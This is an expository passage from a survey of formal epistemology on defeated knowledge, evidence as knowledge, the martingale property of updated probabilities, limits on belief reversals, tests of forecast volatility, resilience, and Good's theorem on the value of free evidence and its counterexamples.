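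They also reject two explanations of how the knowledge disappears. Hawthorne has suggested that a belief is knowledge only if the person would not be wrong in similar cases, and that having similar experiences helps to make cases similar. To know, the visitor would then have to be right in cases where an employee tells her about red lamps and there really are some. But if shared experience matters that much, the case of a brain in a vat with the visitor's experiences is also similar, and nobody knows anything by looking.

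Goldman holds that a person loses justification for a belief if another reliable process available to her would have led her to drop it. For example, Jane has learned from Sarah that the bank opens on Saturdays, but Tom now confidently tells her that it does not. If Tom is a habitual liar and Jane has no reason to suspect it, believing him is not a reliable process. Goldman's account therefore implies that her belief is undefeated, although she clearly ought to reconsider it.

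In *Losing knowledge by thinking about thinking*, Nagel (2019) describes the resulting division between philosophers who conclude that evidence can rationally defeat any basis for knowledge and those who conclude that people can know things unreasonably. Both sides criticize the visitor for ignoring the employee. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that the visitor has a bad intellectual habit, which would leave her with less knowledge in the long run. Baker-Hytch and Benton explain her fault by appeal to a norm that one ought to believe only what one knows. The two sides dispute whether she still *knows* that the widget is red, but they largely agree that a sensible person with her evidence would stop being sure.

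### Evidence as what one knows

Baker-Hytch and Benton separately object to philosophers who explain the loss of knowledge by a fall in probability. Their objection combines two difficulties from the discussion of undercutting. If the visitor's evidence includes the widget's colour, news about lamps cannot lower the probability that the widget is that colour. If her evidence includes only how the widget looks, they doubt that she ever knew its colour.

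One could reply that knowledge requires only a probability above some threshold below 1. Baker-Hytch and Benton object that a person could then still know something after learning evidence against it. For example, she might learn that her lottery has 10,000 tickets rather than a million, but the probability that her ticket will lose would still be 0.9999. This consequence is harmless by itself, because weak counterevidence need not destroy knowledge. A stronger objection is that few people would say she *knows* her ticket will lose, however many tickets there are.

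Timothy Williamson accepts the first half of the dilemma. On his view, a person's evidence is all and only what she knows. This is an attractive account of how people reason. A detective who knows that the window was broken from inside treats that fact as evidence, not merely the fact that it looked that way. But the account makes Kripke's puzzle harder. If Ruth knows that her car is in the car park, that claim has a probability of 1 for her, and it still does given Doug's report. If she simply conditionalized on his report, she would stay certain, as the dogmatist recommends.

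To avoid this, evidence must be something a person can lose. If Ruth stops believing that her car is there, she no longer knows it, and it drops out of her evidence. Her new probability comes from her original prior and whatever she still knows, such as that she parked there and that Doug reported a towing. The same repair to conditionalization handles forgetting. In the factory example, it would lower the visitor's probability from 1 to the 0.2 calculated earlier for a widget that looks red under red lamps.

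The theory therefore describes how Ruth's probabilities change once she has lost her knowledge, but a drop in probability cannot explain why she lost it, because the probability is 1 as long as she knows where her car is. Someone who thinks that evidence is knowledge still has to decide on other grounds whether Harman or Lasonen-Aarnio is right about the case in which Ruth hears Doug out and stubbornly keeps her belief.

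### Rational belief as probable knowledge

Dutant and Littlejohn propose a way to separate the two questions, on which it is rational to believe something if and only if it is sufficiently probable that one is in a position to know it. On this view, a defeater is an indication of ignorance, and it makes a belief irrational when it makes knowledge too improbable.

They derive this from the idea that a belief is good if it amounts to knowledge and bad if it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that knowing something has a value of 1, believing it without knowing it has a value of −4, and suspending judgment has a value of 0. If the probability of knowing is k, the expected value of believing is k − 4(1 − k), which is positive only if k is above 0.8. The threshold view comes from the same calculation with truth in place of knowledge.

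The two views disagree about lotteries. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, the probability that a given ticket will lose is 0.999. But Dutant and Littlejohn think nobody can know in advance that it will lose, so the probability of knowing it is zero and the belief is irrational. In a telephone book with 1,000 entries, exactly one of which is wrong, each entry is also 0.999 likely to be right, but someone who reads a correct entry can come to know the number. The probability of knowledge is therefore about 0.999, and it is rational to believe each entry. Their view removes the lottery paradox but still lets a person rationally believe 1,000 things while knowing one of them is false.

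A belief can even become rational as it becomes less probable. Agnes thinks that the evidence against a suspect, Inge, is purely statistical and makes Inge's guilt 99 percent likely. She then discovers that she mixed up two files, and that the evidence against Inge is actually an eyewitness report that makes her guilt 95 percent likely (both figures are illustrative). Agnes could not have known from the statistics that Inge was guilty, but she may be able to know it from the eyewitness report. On the threshold view, however, the discovery can only weaken Agnes's case for believing that Inge is guilty.

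The proposal also rules out rationally believing something while believing that one cannot know it. If rational belief requires a probability of knowledge above one half, then "I can know this" must be more probable than not. Since only truths can be known, rationally believing "I cannot know this" would require that claim to be more probable than not as well, but two contradictory claims cannot both have a probability above one half.

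Unreasonable knowledge is then a belief that is knowledge even though, on the person's evidence, it probably isn't. The factory visitor may be in this position after she hears about the lamps. Dutant and Littlejohn can call her belief irrational without deciding whether the employee's remark has destroyed her knowledge. But their account is limited if evidence is whatever a person knows. If someone knows *that she knows* something, the probability that she knows it would be 1 on her evidence, and conditionalizing on later evidence could not lower it. Dutant and Littlejohn take no official stand on whether evidence is knowledge, and they see independent reasons to look for an account on which people can know things with a probability below 1.

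Their treatment of higher-order evidence has a weakness. They say it is easy to see how learning about a drug that impairs reasoning could indicate that a person doesn't know a conclusion, even when her premises entail it and the news can't lower its probability. But a perfect conditionalizer in Christensen's drug case would become confident that she was immune, and so would think it very probable that she knew the answer. Considering the probability that she knows the conclusion, rather than the probability that it is true, doesn't help with such cases unless something prevents her from using the disputed conclusion as evidence that her reasoning is sound.

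## How often to expect a reversal, and why gather more evidence

When Ruth sees the wet street, she already knows that news about the street-cleaning truck could overturn her belief that it rained. Probability theory gives her no reason to lower her confidence in advance because of this, and under fairly general conditions it gives her a reason not to avoid neighbours who might have news.

### The average of one's future probabilities

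Ruth's probability for rain is 0.9 when she sees the wet street. The truck came on 5 of the 40 wet mornings in her record, and learning that it came today would take her to 0.2. It stayed away on the other 35, all of which followed rain, so learning that it stayed away would take her to 1. If she weights each result by its probability, the average is

0.125 × 0.2 + 0.875 × 1 = 0.9,

which is her present probability. This is true of anyone who will learn exactly one member of a partition E₁, E₂, … and conditionalize on it. Her expected future probability for H is

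P(E₁) P(H | E₁) + P(E₂) P(H | E₂) + … = P(H and E₁) + P(H and E₂) + … = P(H).

The first step uses the product rule. The second holds because exactly one of the E's is true, so they divide up all the cases in which H is true. The same reasoning applies to each later discovery, so the result holds for any series of discoveries. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*.

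Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to lower her probability on average should therefore lower it today. But even when she expects no change on average, she can know that her probability is more likely to move in one direction than the other. Ruth's probability that it rained has an 87.5 percent chance of rising by 0.1 and a 12.5 percent chance of falling by 0.7.

The result assumes that she will not lose evidence. On the mountain road, the traveller to Shangri-La can foresee that her confidence that she took that road will drop to 0.5 when she arrives, but she has no reason to lower it yet.

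Someone who knew whether it had rained would expect Ruth's probability of rain to move towards the truth. The truck came on only 1 of the 36 rainy mornings, so if it rained, her average probability of rain after learning whether the truck came is 0.978. If it did not rain, the truck must have come, and her probability of rain will be 0.2. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* proves that, in general, the expected probability of a true hypothesis is never lower after new evidence than before, and is higher unless the evidence is uninformative. This is because results favouring a hypothesis are more common when it is true.

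### A limit on reversals

Suppose that a person gives H a probability of 0.95 and then gathers evidence for as long as she likes. Let F be the claim that her probability for H will at some point fall to 0.5 or lower. Consider the first moment at which this happens. Whatever evidence brought her there, not-H is then at least as probable as H. This is true of every possible route to a first fall, so P(not-H | F) is at least 0.5. By the same reasoning as for a single piece of evidence,

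0.5 × P(F) ≤ P(not-H and F) ≤ 0.05,

and P(F) is at most 0.1.

The limit is stricter if the belief is true. Among the cases in which her probability falls this far, those where H is true are no more probable than those where it is false, so their total probability is also at most 0.05. Dividing by P(H) gives

P(F | H) ≤ 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19.

A single test can reach both limits. Suppose that H is true in 95 of 100 equally likely cases, and that an alarm sounds in all 5 cases where H is false and in 5 of those where it is true. The alarm sounds with probability 0.1, and when it does, the probability of H falls from 0.95 to 0.5. Among the 95 cases where H is true, it sounds in 5, or 1 in 19.

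The limit of 0.1 is the same as the earlier limit for a single piece of evidence, so the chance of such a reversal is at most 0.1 whether a person will read one report or study the question for forty years. Repeated reversals are much less likely. After a fall to 0.5, the chance of ever returning to 0.95 is at most 0.5/0.95, and the chance of then falling to 0.5 again is at most 0.1. The chance of the whole sequence, including the first fall, is at most 1 in 190.

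Like the limit for a single piece of evidence, these limits apply to a person's own probabilities. If she has been overconfident, she may see more reversals than they allow.

### Misleading statistical evidence

The statistician Richard Royall gave a similar limit that does not depend on anyone's prior. Evidence favours hypothesis B over hypothesis A by a factor of *k* if it is *k* times as probable under B as under A. If A is true, the probability that an experiment will favour B by at least this factor is at most 1/*k*. This is because the results that favour B this strongly have a total probability under A of at most 1/*k* times their total probability under B, which cannot exceed 1.

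To lower a belief from 0.95 to 0.5, evidence must favour not-H by a factor of 19, so Royall's limit is again 1/19. Pruss (2012) connects the inequality to the probabilities of hypotheses and notes that a series of experiments can count as one large experiment. Evidence may become uninformative so quickly that a person never becomes sure of the truth. But if she is right about how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, no series of experiments is guaranteed to convince her of a falsehood.

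The limit still holds for a researcher who keeps collecting data and stops only when they favour her preferred hypothesis. If that hypothesis is false and she waits until the data favour it by a factor of 20, there is at least a 95 percent chance that she will never reach that point. With an ordinary significance test, by contrast, a researcher who checks the result after every observation and can continue indefinitely is sure to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

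### Whether people change their minds too much

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used the martingale property to test real forecasts without needing to know what evidence the forecasters had. They compared *movement*, the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, with the reduction in *uncertainty*, defined as p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at certainty. For anyone who conditionalizes, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

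The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability changes from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

For example, suppose someone is about to watch two fair coins land, one after the other. Her probability that both will be heads starts at 0.25. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 1 or 0, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

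A person who often changes her mind by large amounts without becoming more certain is therefore probably not conditionalizing. One volatile series seldom proves this, so Augenblick and Rabin analysed large collections of forecasts:

| Source | Size | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, an algorithm that gives baseball teams' chances during a game | 11,753 games | 0.931 |
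| Betfair, a market for bets on sport | 286,257 events | 1.046 |

The volunteers' probabilities moved 20 percent more than they should have. The excess movement was partly a stable personal trait, since people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second. Careless reporting could produce extra movement too, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50 percent. The forecasters were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

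Augenblick and Rabin show that excess movement can come from giving too little weight to old evidence or too much to new evidence. The test cannot show which mistake the volunteers made. Either way, excess movement means their probabilities tended to move back towards 0.5, so their confident forecasts were less secure than they should have been.

The baseball algorithm's forecasts moved slightly too little, perhaps because it relied on up to ten years of past games and the sport had changed. The betting market came close to the correct ratio, and excluding the smallest trades brought it closer still, to 1.012. But these market figures describe only prices, so individual bettors may have overreacted in ways that cancelled out.

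The test can also detect when someone fails to use their total evidence, which a check of accuracy could miss. Suppose that each day a forecaster discards everything she learned before that day and reports the correct probability given the new evidence alone. It may rain on 80 percent of the days when she gives rain a probability of 0.8, but her forecasts will swing back and forth far too much.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone with this habit would revise her beliefs too much after a series of minor reports and too little after strong evidence such as a laboratory test result.

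### Resilience and the weight of evidence

The limit of 0.1 applies to every belief held at 0.95, but some are much more secure than others. A probability is *resilient* if further evidence would move it very little.

Take two coins, each of which has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads on the next toss. Nobody has examined the first coin, and its bias (the proportion of heads it would produce in the long run) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this a uniform, or Beta(1, 1), prior. The second coin has a Beta(100, 100) prior, which is what a person with a uniform prior would have after seeing 99 heads and 99 tails. With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is

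(*a* + *h*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

After one head, the probability that the first coin will land heads again is 2/3, while for the second coin it is 101/201, or about 0.502. After ten heads in a row, the probabilities are 0.917 and 0.524. The probability of heads was 0.5 for both coins at the start, but that number did not show how evidence would change each coin's probability.

Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but on his view it always adds weight. The second coin's probability has more weight than the first's and is also more resilient, but a probability can have great weight without being resilient. Suppose that a manufacturer's detailed records show that a box contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. The probability that a coin from this box will land heads is 0.5, and the records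 give it great weight. Yet one toss will move the probability of heads on the same coin's next toss to 1 or 0.

Resilience also depends on the kind of evidence. A thousand tosses can make a probability resilient to the result of one more toss, but not to the discovery that someone has switched the coin. Leitgeb's stability theory includes a related requirement, that a belief withstand all compatible evidence that bears on a question.

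If someone has to bet on the next toss immediately at even money, her expected gain is zero with either of the first two coins. If she can watch one toss first and then bet on the same side coming up again, her expected gain per unit staked is 1/3 with the first coin but only about 0.005 with the second. Low resilience is therefore a reason to look for more evidence before acting.

### Why free evidence is worth having

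Keynes asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, people should prefer to act on the one based on more evidence, and found the question "highly perplexing". In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a similar problem for logical theories of probability. Under these theories, a horse can have one correct chance of winning relative to a little evidence and a different correct chance relative to more. Ayer asked why a bettor should use the second.

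I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a theorem: someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before she chooses. Others had reached the idea earlier. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote a version in an unpublished two-page note from the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published another in 1931, which Torsell (2024) discusses in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

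Hosiasson compared two people who make the same series of bets, one of whom has a fuller description of each case. Torsell illustrates Hosiasson's argument with a bag of coins that are fair on average. Forty percent of the coins are red and land heads 80 percent of the time, and the rest are blue and land heads 30 percent of the time. A person who cannot see the colours expects to gain nothing from 100 even-money bets of one unit each. Someone who sees them can bet on heads for the 40 red coins and tails for the 60 blue ones, and expects to gain 24 units from each group, or 48 in all.

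Hosiasson gave two arguments for gathering more evidence. In the first, she assumed that outcomes occur exactly as often as their probabilities suggest, and concluded that a better-informed bettor will actually gain at least as much as a less-informed one. In the second, she compared only expected gains. She preferred the second because she saw no necessary connection between probabilities and frequencies.

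Good's proof covers any set of acts and any experiment whose possible results form a partition. Let *u*(A, H) be the utility of act A if hypothesis H is true. For each act A and result E, define

f(A, E) = the sum, over all the hypotheses H, of P(H and E) × u(A, H).

This is the amount that the cases with result E contribute to the expected utility of A. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all the results, so the best she can expect is

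the maximum, over acts, of [f(A, E₁) + f(A, E₂) + …].

Someone who waits can choose the best act for each result, so she expects

[maximum of f(A, E₁)] + [maximum of f(A, E₂)] + ….

The second total cannot be smaller, because she could choose the same act whatever the result. It is larger unless one act is best for every possible result.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to choosing tax rules for the United States. A government that wants the highest total income does at least as well by choosing the best rules for each state as by imposing one set on all of them.

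Good also applied the theorem to evidence a person already has. She can treat that evidence as a written record and consulting it as a free observation, so the theorem gives a practical justification for the requirement of total evidence.

### An example with an imperfect test

Suppose that H has a probability of 0.8, and that a bet on H wins 1 if H is true and loses 3 if it is false. The expected value of the bet is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth taking. A free test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether H is true or false. In 100 cases, the results would be:

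| | Test favours H | Test opposes H |
|---|---|---|
| H true | 72 | 8 |
| H false | 2 | 18 |

If the test favours H, the probability of H rises to 72/74, or 0.973, and she should bet. If it opposes H, the probability falls to 8/26, or 0.308, and she should decline, because the bet is worth taking only if H is more than 75 percent likely. Over 100 cases, she gains 72 from the bets she wins and loses 2 × 3 = 6 on the others, a net gain of 66. The test raises her expected value per case from 0.2 to 0.66.

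In 8 of the 100 cases, the test leads her to give up a true belief, and she misses a win of 1. In 18 others, it saves her from losing 3. She misses out on 8 and avoids losing 54, so she gains 46 overall. Someone who avoided the test to protect a true belief, as Kripke's dogmatist might, would be right to do so in those 8 cases but could not tell in advance that she was in one of them.

The test would be worth buying at any price below 0.46. A test that was right only 55 percent of the time would be worthless, because even an unfavourable result would leave the probability of H at about 0.77, high enough that she would still bet.

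Ramsey's approach connects the theorem to the result about expected probabilities. If H has probability p, the best choice is worth zero when p is below 0.75 and 4p − 3 when it is above. The graph of this value is a flat line that bends upward at 0.75. The test replaces a probability of 0.8 with either 0.973 or 0.308, and the average is still 0.8. A straight line between two points on a graph that bends only upward never passes below the graph, so spreading out the probabilities this way cannot lower the average value of the best choice.

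*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) describes a version by Graham Oddie that concerns accuracy instead of practical gain. A person who gives H a probability of p expects her squared error to be p(1 − p), which Augenblick and Rabin call uncertainty. In this example, the test lowers her expected squared error from 0.16 to about 0.075. Free evidence can therefore be worth having even for someone with no bet to make.

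The theorem also matters for legal practice. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that cost should be the only reason to exclude evidence from a trial, and questioned the English rule against using evidence of bad character to show guilt. Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, in *The principle of total evidence reprised*, apply the theorem to a murder trial in Venice. They report that the court relied on a match between the victim's DNA and traces on a necklace from the suspect's home, although a fingermark in the victim's blood and shoe marks at the scene did not match the suspect. Considering those findings would have cost almost nothing. Lindley's argument about bad character is weaker, because jurors may give such evidence more weight than it deserves, and the theorem applies only to people who respond to evidence correctly.

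### When more evidence seems to do harm

Skyrms sets out this assumption and others. The person must be certain that she will conditionalize and then choose the best act. The observation must also leave the situation unchanged. Costello violates this last condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to check that it is dry, which leaves the match unusable.

**Imprecise probabilities.** Some philosophers hold that a person with little evidence should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to plausible decision rules for such people. For example, suppose someone can pay 40 cents for a bet that returns $1 if a fair coin landed heads. Her probability that a certain horse won a race is the range from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend offers to tell her whether this is true: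 the coin landed heads if and only if the horse won.

If it is true, the probability of heads equals the probability that the horse won. If it is false, the probability of heads equals the probability that the horse lost. Either answer therefore widens her probability for heads from 0.5 to the range 0.1 to 0.9. If she judges a bet by its lowest expected value, the bet is worth 10 cents before she hears the answer and minus 30 cents afterwards, so she will turn it down whatever her friend says. By her present standards, she would do better not to hear the answer.

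Bradley and Steele prefer decision theories that permit her to avoid free evidence to those that require her to avoid it. One could also blame the cautious rule, since it makes her give up a good bet in response to an answer she could have ignored.

The theorem also fails for some theories that allow more aversion to risk than expected utility theory does. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives an example using Lara Buchak's theory. Three outcomes have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One lottery pays 2, 1 or 0 in these outcomes, and another pays −1, 4 or 0. A cautious person values a lottery by starting with its worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the *square* of the probability of doing at least that well. She values the first lottery at 0.28 and the second at 0.14. If she learns that the third outcome will not occur, the values become 1.11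 and 1.22, so she switches to the second. If she learns that it will occur, both pay nothing. Finding out whether the third outcome will occur would therefore lead her to the lottery she now values less.

**Inexact observation.** Ahmed and Salow's main example is Williamson's unmarked clock, this time with 60 positions. Suppose a glance rules out every position except the hand's true one and its two neighbours, leaving those three equally likely. Before looking, a person can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is odd, or the same amount for a matching bet on even. Each bet has a 0.5 probability of winning, so it is worth only 50 cents and she should buy neither.

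If she looks and the hand is at 53, her evidence leaves open positions 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. If the hand is at an even position, she buys the bet on odd and also loses. She can work this out beforehand, so she should refuse to look. Good's proof does not apply because the possible pieces of evidence overlap and so do not form a partition.

One reply is that people can always tell what their evidence is. If she knew that her evidence left exactly 52, 53 and 54, she could infer that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow answer that such exact knowledge is implausible after a glance. She might still notice that she wants to bet on even and infer that the position is odd, but they give a variant that blocks this inference. Suppose she gets a slightly longer look whenever the position is odd, enough to identify it exactly, but cannot tell that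 the look was longer. She will then want to bet on odd every time, so she can't infer the position from her preference. She will win 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents the other half.

Another reply is that a glance should make the true position more likely than its neighbours. With the figures from Chloe's case (0.5 for the true position and 0.25 for each neighbour), odd and even are equally likely after a glance, and she buys neither bet. Ahmed and Salow's example works only if each neighbour has a probability above 0.25. They point out that perception could work like that. This possibility is enough to show that the theorem is not a truism, but not that people often have reason to look away from clocks.

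They replace Good's advice with the principle that one should make one's act depend on the true answer to a question whenever this is free. One could satisfy this principle by having a computer read the clock exactly and place the right bet, even if one never learned the time. Ye keeps the preference for more evidence but restricts it to people who will follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand. Such a person can look at the clock safely, because she can at least stick to her plan of buying neither bet. She can also listen to the friend's answer about the coin and still take the bet.

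Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives four more cases, in which getting the evidence changes the choice. In the simplest, someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and can first find out who the villain is, which would spoil the novel. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that reading the novel with and without knowing the ending are different acts. Another possible reply is that the information isn't free, because she loses the suspense. Either reply saves the usual advice to gather free evidence, but anyone applying that advice then has to consider how having the information would affect the person, as well as what she would learn from it.

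In another case, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a woman would choose without further evidence, and puts $1 in that box. She is sure that he is right, so she expects to get $1 if she chooses without further evidence. If she first reads a note that names the winning box with 90 percent reliability, she will follow it and expect only 90 cents. Good's formula values her uninformed choice at 50 cents, the expected value of either box before she chooses. But her own inclination is a perfect guide to the money, and if she reads the note, she will follow a less reliable guide instead.

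In a third case, looking out of a window to see whether it is raining also tells a person something about the contents of two boxes. The black box contains $1 if a predictor expected her to look, and the white box contains $2 if the predictor did not. She is at first 50 percent confident of each. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box. Before deciding whether to look, she values looking and taking the black box at 50 cents, and not looking and taking the white box at $1. The proof does not allow for the extra information that looking gives her about the boxes.

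The last case is a version of *Newcomb's problem*, which Skyrms also discusses. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. She may look inside the opaque box first, and the predictor has taken this into account. According to *evidential decision theory*, she should choose the act that would be the best news about what she will get. Once she has looked, taking both boxes is better whatever she sees, so looking is a sign that the opaque box is empty. She therefore should not look, according to this theory. In *causal decision theory*, acts are judged by what they cause, and looking cannot change what is already in the box. Pettigrew reports a proof by Michael Nielsen that, within a broad class of decision theories, Good's theorem holds only for certain causal ones.
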